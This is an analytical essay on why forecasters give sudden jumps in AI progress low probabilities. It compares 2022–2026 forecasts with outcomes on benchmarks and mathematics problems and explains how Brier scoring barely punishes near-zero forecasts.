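# Why forecasters give sudden jumps in AI progress almost no chance, and how to correct it

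## What counts as a jump in AI progress and as a near-zero forecast

In 2022, a group of superforecasters, people with certified records of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, estimated a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students. An AI system reached that level in July 2025.

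The 2.3% comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about threats to humanity. The organisers published the results of the first 38 questions to resolve in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Forecasters assign probabilities to AI's future abilities and effects, which help governments and companies decide how soon to prepare. A sudden jump would leave the least time to prepare, so its probability matters a good deal even when it is small. Some critics think skilled forecasters put that probability far too low. Judging this criticism requires clear definitions, because "jump", "fast" and "takeoff" each have several meanings.

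### Fast progress, jumps and feedback

An index of AI ability can rise steeply while staying on its existing trend. It can also jump above that trend once and then return to its earlier growth rate. Or its growth rate can increase each year because AI systems do more of the research that produces better AI systems. In each case, the invented figures below start at 100 and end at nearly the same value.

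| Pattern | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast but on trend: 40 points every year | 100 | 140 | 180 | 220 | 260 |
| One jump: 10 points a year, but 130 in year 2 | 100 | 110 | 240 | 250 | 260 |
| Feedback: 10 points, then double the gain each year | 100 | 110 | 130 | 170 | 250 |

Someone who looked only at the start and at year 4 could not tell these histories apart.

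A discontinuity is progress far above the past trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of the history of technology, measures discontinuities in years, dividing the gain by the past yearly rate and subtracting the years that passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and 5 years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The study calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and those of 100 years or more large.

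In the table, the jump in year 2 brings 13 years of progress in one year, a discontinuity of 12 years. The feedback row stays far below ten years. Each year brings two years' worth of progress at the previous year's pace, so the excess is always one year, even though the pace has grown eightfold by the end. A search for discontinuities would therefore miss the scenario that worries many people most.

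The measure also depends on the trend one draws through the earlier points. AI Impacts found that the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which steepens faster. AI benchmarks have short histories, so the choice of curve matters even more for them.

The clearest change in recent AI data is a change of slope. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the best score on one broad index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and dates the change to April 2024. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, also by Epoch AI, fitted rival curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures had sped up, and a pair of separate straight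 lines did best on those three. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method of that sort can steepen a trend even if AI is not speeding up AI research.

### Measuring takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or from transforming the economy a little to transforming it far more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. These labels do not define when a takeoff starts or ends.

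In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test for takeoff speed using economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the general form of the test to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. It found only two apparent fast cases, both before 3000 BC, a period for which estimates are sparse.

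Even a "slow" takeoff would be much faster than today's growth. Doubling the economy in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while at 3%, roughly the world's recent rate, doubling takes 23 years. A forum post titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that people will take the word to mean there is more time, and prefers "smooth" and "sharp". *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates the problem with a calculation, which assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour and that its output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1% of human output. AI growth alone nearly doubled total output over those four years, and a little human growth completes the doubling. The takeoff therefore counts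 as slow, even though AI went from a negligible share of the economy to half of it in four years.

World output may also respond late, since firms need time to reorganise around a new technology. Other tests measure AI itself. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. The answer depends on "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation used for a model with the quality of its algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

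METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, built a forecasting question on this quantity together with the Forecasting Research Institute: will there be a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least the factor it grew by in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024? A yes means at least a threefold speed-up in the exponent. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold in those six years, and a yes would require millionfold growth in two years, or a thousandfold a year. The answer can't be measured directly, so the question relies on an imagined panel of experts to compare the economic value of models that may differ enormously.

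According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause of the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, interprets the findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold (2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

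That looks like the beginning of feedback, but there are two reasons for doubt. First, the shape of the curve is uncertain. A pseudonymous forum user, dprkay (2026), replotted the points in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a substantial jump with one model, Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fit them quite well. The source is weak, but with so few models, a jump and an acceleration are hard to distinguish. Second, a benchmark index can rise faster than useful work does. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of task that AI completes in real work inside OpenAI and Google with the length implied by benchmark extrapolations, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long.

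### Scoring a probability

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster predicts. Of *n* events given probability *p*, about *n* × *p* should happen, so about 10 of 200 events given a 5% chance. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single forecast.

Two common scores do apply to single forecasts, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The superforecasters' 2.3% on the Olympiad scores (0.023 − 1)², or 0.955, close to the worst possible score of 1. The logarithmic score is −log *p*, where *p* is now the probability given to the actual outcome. In base 2, the same forecast scores 5.4 bits, and a forecast of zero would have scored infinity.

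The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores shows how far an outcome should shift trust from one to the other. Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects more abrupt progress, had publicly disagreed about the Olympiad too. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives the probability of a gold medal as 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky. A gold medal would put Yudkowsky one bit ahead, because 16% is twice 8%, while Christiano would lead by about an eighth of a bit if there were no gold.

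A probability of 1% or less counts as near-zero, and one between 1% and 10% as low. By that standard the Olympiad forecast was low, but the same superforecasters gave a near-zero chance, 1%, that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Domain experts gave it 9%.

### Who makes the forecasts

The METR survey describes superforecasters as people who either finished in the top 2% in one of the four years of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, or achieved high accuracy on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. They earned the title mostly on questions that resolved within about a year, and few such questions involve an unprecedented change.

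Domain experts know the subject but may have no forecasting record. The term is used loosely. Of the eight AI experts in METR's survey, five had a relevant degree or research experience in machine learning, and all had some experience of forecasting AI trends. Open platforms such as Metaculus collect forecasts from anyone who signs up. On prediction markets, people trade on outcomes, and the price serves as a probability. These groups can give very different forecasts. When Christiano posted the Olympiad bet, a reader opened a market on Manifold, which uses play money, and another trader soon pushed its price down from 58% to 40%. The superforecasters' figure from the same year was 2.3%. The market's price deserves only modest weight, because the market was new and thinly traded and the second trader complained that the bet would tie up funds for years.

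AI systems have recently started forecasting too, and several are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on an ongoing benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, however. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the answer, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. On Metaculus, professional forecasters still lead slightly, according to BenWilson (2026) in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. Nobody yet knows how well AI systems' skill at forecasting carries over to unusual questions, which Alexander (2026) names as the main open problem in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Whether AI progress will suddenly jump is an extremely unusual question.

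### Two claims about low forecasts

The case against skilled forecasters combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that they give jumps near-zero probabilities, and the second is that these probabilities are too low.

The evidence for the first claim is mixed, because near-zero forecasts exist but depend heavily on who is forecasting and on the exact outcome being forecast. In the METR survey, the ten superforecasters gave a threefold speed-up a median probability of 8%, while the experts gave it 20%. The superforecasters' medians fell below 0.5% only for extreme consequences, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year, for which the experts' medians exceeded 18%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 a larger panel of superforecasters gave a 23% chance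 to AI having an impact by 2040 on the scale of agriculture, and 8.5% to one on the scale of the rise of humans. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that even Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

The second claim does not follow directly from the Olympiad result. If a calibrated forecaster gives 2.3% to many events, about one in 43 of them will happen. A run of surprises on AI benchmarks is weaker evidence than the same number of independent surprises, because the same underlying progress drives them all. People also remember forecasts that were too low more than those that were too high. In 2022, superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the Forecasting Research Institute puts the actual figure at 0.01 million. Epoch AI's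 *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that median forecasts for AI benchmarks in 2025 were mostly close.

An outcome can surprise people without being a jump. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medal was incremental progress. The AI systems solved five of the six problems, all rated 25 or lower on a difficulty scale kept by the coach of the US team. No system solved the sixth, which was rated 50. Two months earlier, Google had announced that one of its models had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national contest. On this reading, the forecasters of 2022 misjudged how fast AI was improving, but the improvement was still gradual. Todd (2026) describes making a similar mistake in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend of the previous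 year would last, so Todd's forecasts often split the difference between the old trend and the new one, and were too slow.

A forecaster who consistently underestimates the trend will also give too low a probability to AI reaching any given level by a given date. Suppose a forecaster's beliefs about AI's level in 2030 follow a bell curve, and a threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above its centre. The chance of reaching it is 1%. If the centre should have been one standard deviation higher, the chance should have been 9%. But a forecaster can be wrong about the trend and still give the right probability to a jump above it. Checking that probability would require comparing many such forecasts with what happened. No such comparison exists yet for AI, while earthquakes, recessions and epidemics have much longer records.

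## What forecasters predicted about AI and what happened

The forecasting record for AI is short, but several groups recorded probabilities early enough to compare them with what happened. Most of these forecasts are about the level AI would reach by a given date. A few are about acceleration, and nearly all of those can't be scored yet.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Four of these concerned AI test results: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic and professional subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the outcomes with the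 probabilities each group had given them.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the superforecasters' probability. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that figure would be right only if the outcomes were independent. Progress in large language models drove all four, so the experts' real lead is much smaller. The experts also underestimated the pace of progress, giving each outcome less than a 50% chance.

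Both groups made the opposite error on clean energy, expecting more progress than occurred. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Across the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. However, individual participants failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend.

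Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who habitually predicts little change will be accurate on most such questions but wrong about a subject that is changing fast. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat trend extrapolation. Accuracy on the resolved questions also had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risks, so the tournament can't yet be used to judge whose long-term forecasts deserve more trust.

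Forecasters had underestimated AI progress on benchmarks before. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. Their median forecast for MATH in June 2022 was about 13%, but the best model reached about 50%. That result came out while the tournament was running, so its participants could have taken it into account. The journalist Kelsey Piper and a co-author later concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people.

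In their public bet on the Olympiad, Christiano gave the medal an 8% chance, almost the same as the tournament's experts, and Yudkowsky gave it 16%, seven times the superforecasters' figure. All of them thought the medal was unlikely, but they disagreed about how unlikely.

### Benchmarks and revenue in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects monthly forecasts from several hundred computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers, along with about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. In late 2025 the institute asked the panel about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*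 reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

Five years of expected progress had happened almost at once, but the test was small. It had 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five solved, and each further problem adds nearly seven percentage points. A reader pointed out in a comment on the results that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 added two to that total. The forecasters clearly expected progress to be slower than it was, though the rise from one problem to five exaggerates how much AI as a whole had improved. Forecasts also varied widely among experts and among superforecasters, a quarter of whom expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

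LEAP members did somewhat better in spring 2026, when they forecast the 80% time horizon. This is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. The record had doubled in under three weeks, which was close to the increase forecasters expected over eight months.

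In October 2026 Todd scored forecasts from the preceding 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. What company heads expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd had joined LEAP in August 2025 and expected faster progress than most of its members did. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, close to the 97% he had forecast for 2030.

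Todd says forecasters not only split the difference between an old trend and a faster new one, but also misread percentages. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a model gain two points in a year and expects two more the next year will soon be guessing far too low, at least until scores approach the maximum.

Todd's review is limited evidence because Todd both chose the forecasts to score and made some of them, and because a single period of fast progress affected them all. The review also records that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

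Some benchmark forecasts were accurate. In Epoch AI's comparison for 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. But while the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that scored 24%, when the previous best was 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that people who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast below 24% for the end of 2025. Respondents who knew of it gave much higher figures. Forecasters who know the latest result can evidently predict the next year quite well, but they are much worse at anticipating a result like o3's.

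People who expected very fast progress have made the opposite error. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in its first year had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this to about 75%. However, the scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual rate at around $65 billion.

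Forecasters are revising their views upwards, but not by much. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how large AI's impact will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters were the more sceptical group in the 2022 results, but they no longer are on every question. They now expect AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon in 2028, two years before the experts' median date. Their median year for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, is 2047, against the experts' 2050.

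### A mathematics prize with a waiting period

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, when forecasters began to ask whether AI would solve another. Their forecasts are hard to compare because the questions had different conditions.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers when AI would be able to solve a long-standing problem of this kind. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports probabilities that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the prize problems by set dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who works on LEAP, explains his own answer to the same question. Metaculus'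 *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Late 2023 | 27 years away |
| AI researchers, later survey (Todd) | December 2024 | About 2054 |
| 277 experts (LEAP) | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
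| Mayland (Forecasting Research Institute) | Late 2025 | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| 17 forecasters (Metaculus) | Before September 2026 | Median December 2035, 26.5% before 2030 |

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the six remaining problems, together with a version that a computer proof checker could verify. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that a smooth fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the result massive but notes a controversy over credit and training data. Two mathematicians had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year using AI tools, including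 some of OpenAI's.

People at OpenAI were surprised too. A week before the announcement, after hearing rumours of solutions elsewhere, the company had an unreleased model try all six problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Up to 10,000 copies of the model worked at once, for about 88 hours in all.

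By Mayland's account, the 2% forecast for 2027 mostly reflected the rules for resolving the question, not views about mathematics or AI. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does, and the institute must wait at least two years after publication. A solution therefore had to be published by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. Recognition took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture. Mayland was pleased to find the waiting period because it justified a forecast close to zero.

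That reading was correct, because a proof released in September 2026 can't satisfy the rule before September 2028. The 2027 question should therefore resolve "no" even though AI solved the problem in 2026. Mayland's 2% will then get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004, and the experts' 10% will get 0.01. If the question had been about the proof itself, the scores would have been 0.96 and 0.81. Anyone who saw only the final scores would conclude that these forecasters had judged AI's progress in mathematics well.

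The 2030 figures are more informative about that. To count by the end of 2030, a proof must be published by the end of 2028, so Mayland's 40% implies at least a 40% chance of a published solution within about three years. That is a bold forecast from the same person who gave the 2%. The experts' 10% for 2027 is harder to understand, because under the rules it would mean a 10% chance of a solution within four months of the survey. Many of the experts were probably forecasting when the problem would be solved, not the institute's decision. In LEAP's summary of their reasoning, mainly those who gave low probabilities raised the waiting rule.

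The same people also made factual claims, some of them wrong. Many doubted that the current kind of AI could come up with the new ideas such a problem demands, and several thought solving one would take entirely new architectures. The president of the Clay Institute had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Others relied on the base rate of one solution in 25 years, or 4% a year. Mayland thought even this was too high, because the problems had existed for about 100 years on average, counting the years before the prize as well as after. Seven problems over 100 years make 700 problem-years with one solution. That gives the six remaining problems a combined chance of just under 1% a year, but neither this rate nor the 4% rate allows for a new kind of solver.

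The most useful clue came in January 2025, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Later press reports identified it as Navier–Stokes. Forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited his statement, while those who gave low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed it as company talk. The press reports named the right problem, and Hassabis's date was off by about two months, although a different company solved it first. Mayland gave the statement more weight than anything else. Todd, who gave only a 7% chance by December 2027, had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights.

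### The Riemann hypothesis and the reaction to it

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how closely the prime numbers follow a regular pattern, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude, and a proof checker has confirmed it. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) recounts that only days earlier, the central estimate on Metaculus for a solution had been 2035. A month before that, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050.

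Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that many Metaculus users do not keep their forecasts up to date, so people probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than the site's estimate of 2035, though nowhere near 2026. The estimate had already moved from the 2040s since July, and there were good reasons for it to move further. On October 6, OpenAI had announced 722 manuscripts that solved open problems, including one that proved a weaker form of the hypothesis. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, at a dinner the night before Alpöge's announcement, someone suggested to him that a full proof was still several years away. Aaronson cited the weaker result and advised against being sure of such things.

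Claude made the worst forecast. When a user asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". A short window does justify a small number, but if the chance of a proof is the same every day, a median date in mid-2035 implies a chance of about 0.9% in any 40 days. At 0.05%, the median would be about 150 years away. Forecasters may have expected the chance to rise over time, which would put the early windows below 0.9%. After the results of September and October, though, little supported a figure so far below the Metaculus estimate. When Claude reviewed its error, it thought its biggest mistake was failing to treat the question as evidence, since people tend to ask about a proof in the next few weeks when there is news of one.

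The announcement then moved forecasts on P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Within about a week, a real-money prediction market's price for a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%, or from odds of 1:19 to at least 1:1. To justify that rise, the news would have to be at least 19 times as likely in a world where P versus NP is resolved before 2028 as in a world where it is not.

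Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction but also thinks the original 5% was too low. Mowshowitz considers the same market's 16% chance of a verified resolution within 37 days too high, and its odds for later dates too low. After a bad surprise, a forecaster can overestimate the chance of something happening soon and still underestimate its chance over the longer run.

These cases show that forecasters expected the results too late, but not whether the results were discontinuities.

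### Forecasts of acceleration

Few surveys have asked directly about acceleration. The METR survey, a small pilot run with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked how likely a threefold speed-up was before 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Participants also repeated the forecast assuming that certain test results had come in.

The groups came close to agreeing when they assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts then gave the speed-up a 20.5% chance and the superforecasters 18%. METR concludes that such a result would settle most of the disagreement. But the superforecasters changed their forecast while the experts hardly changed theirs, which is odd if automating research is the main route to a speed-up. The experts may have expected AI to pass this test anyway, or the median of eight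 people may be too rough to show the effect.

The AI experts and superforecasters both thought they would learn little from a superhuman score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day, because many of them already expected one by 2027. The AI experts in the pilot thought a threefold speed-up would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

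Experts and superforecasters differed most on four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and the sudden changes in world energy use. Experts gave probabilities above 18%, while superforecasters gave probabilities below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold speed-up did not close this gap. Both groups raised their probabilities by similar factors, so the superforecasters' probabilities remained low. For example, tripling 0.4% gives 1.2%, while tripling 18% gives 54%.

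In their written reasons, the experts generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and expected this to change energy use massively. The superforecasters were divided on whether the speed-up would mean AGI had arrived, and doubted that AGI would change energy use so much, citing physical and technical barriers and the likelihood that people would intervene. METR warns that the medians are fragile, because individual answers to several questions differed by factors of a thousand or more. With so few participants, replacing one or two of them could have changed the medians considerably.

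AI Impacts put a related question to a much larger group, surveying AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The last round had 2,778 respondents, of whom about 300 received each question about an intelligence explosion. These questions started from the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues report that in all three years the median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become explosive within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within 30 years.

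The survey also asked AI researchers about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent chose "41–60%" as the chance that this argument is broadly correct, again in all three years.

These answers assume that high-level machine intelligence already exists, so they can't be compared directly with forecasts for a fixed year. In 2023 the researchers gave a 10% chance that it would be feasible by 2027. Multiplying this by 20% gives about a 2% chance of explosive progress by 2029 through that route. This estimate is crude, because an early arrival might make an explosion more likely. But it shows how someone can take the feedback argument seriously and still give a low probability for the next few years.

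Small differences in wording also changed the researchers' answers a great deal. Those who named a year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for set years put it 34 years away. The researchers' date was 2047 for the automation of all tasks, but 2116 for the automation of all occupations. Only 15% of those contacted took part, although *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the study by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, found that most groups had responded at similar rates. A figure like 20% is therefore good evidence that these researchers see a real possibility, but it doesn't reliably measure how large they think that possibility is.

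Economists are the most cautious about AI's consequences. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) described a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and completes years of research in months or days. Even in that scenario, economists expected the US economy to grow only 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecast. An economy growing at 3.5% takes about 20 years to double, while Christiano's definition of a *slow* takeoff requires a doubling in four years.

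Doubts about AI's abilities explain only part of this caution, since the average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect it. Those who expected little change cited slow adoption, infrastructure bottlenecks and the history of earlier technologies. But 3.5% is a central estimate, so we can't tell from it what chance economists would give to growth of 20% or 30%. The range of outcomes they considered plausible widened greatly under the rapid scenario.

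Reports of such surveys can also present other kinds of answers as probabilities. For example, LEAP's 23% figure for a rapid scenario by 2030 was the share of panellists expected to choose that scenario, as a discussion under *Introducing LEAP* established.

### Who gives near-zero probabilities

None of these groups gave a median of 1% or less for acceleration itself. The lowest was the superforecasters' 8% for a threefold speed-up. The near-zero forecasts were for events later in the chain of events, and most came from superforecasters. They gave each of the pilot's four extreme events less than 0.5%, and in 2022 they gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The other near-zero forecast was Claude's 0.05% for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

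Claude's forecast is the only one of these that has resolved, and it was wrong. The superforecasters' near-zero forecasts have not resolved, so the evidence against them is that the same group underestimated AI's abilities even when it gave higher probabilities, from 2.3% to about 20%. That record is a good reason to raise their estimates of what AI will be able to do, but a weaker reason to raise their estimates of the consequences. Doubling world energy use within a year, for example, would also require power stations, fuel and permits, which the tests of AI's abilities did not measure.

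## Why scores rarely punish a probability that is too low

Regular scores in forecasting tournaments should help people correct consistent errors, but they hardly help with probabilities near zero. A probability that is ten times too low can worsen a forecaster's score less than a trivial error on a nearly even bet.

### What a tenfold error costs

Suppose one event has a true chance of 3% and a forecaster says 0.3%, while another has a true chance of 53% and the forecaster says 50%. If *q* is the true chance and *p* the forecast, the expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term remains even when the forecast is perfect, so the error adds (*p* − *q*)². The error worsens the expected logarithmic score by *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)), using natural logarithms.

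| True chance | Forecast | Brier cost of the error | Logarithmic cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3% | 0.0007 | 0.042 |
| 53% | 50% | 0.0009 | 0.002 |

The Brier score penalizes the tenfold error less than the other error, but the logarithmic score penalizes it over 20 times as much as the other. Forecasters in a tournament that uses the Brier score therefore learn little about tenfold errors. Reducing an error on an ordinary question from ten percentage points to nine lowers the Brier penalty by 0.0019, more than twice as much as completely correcting the 0.3% forecast would.

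Rounding down also improves the score most of the time. A forecaster who believes 3% but says zero improves their Brier score by 0.0009 if the event doesn't happen and worsens it by 0.059 if it does. Rounding down slightly worsens the score on average, because the Brier score is "proper", meaning that an honest forecast has the best expected score, but it improves the score 97% of the time. Over 20 independent questions like this, there is a 54% chance that none of the events happens and the person who rounded down finishes ahead. Dan Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that going almost to zero would help his Brier score, though in that case the question's rules justified such a low forecast.

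A forecast of zero can even score better than a reasonable estimate. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, point out that under the Brier score, zero does better on average than any forecast more than twice the true chance. If the true chance is 10%, for example, zero beats 25%. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, uses this example to argue that meteorologists should abandon the score. That goes too far, because the difference between 0.3% and 3% doesn't matter for many decisions, although it matters a great deal to someone preparing for a disaster.

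The logarithmic score gives a larger penalty for a probability that is too low, but no more often. A forecaster who says 0.3% still scores slightly better than one who says 3% every time nothing happens, and scores worse only when the event occurs. Over the same 20 questions, the forecaster who says 0.3% again has a 54% chance of finishing ahead.

### How many questions it takes

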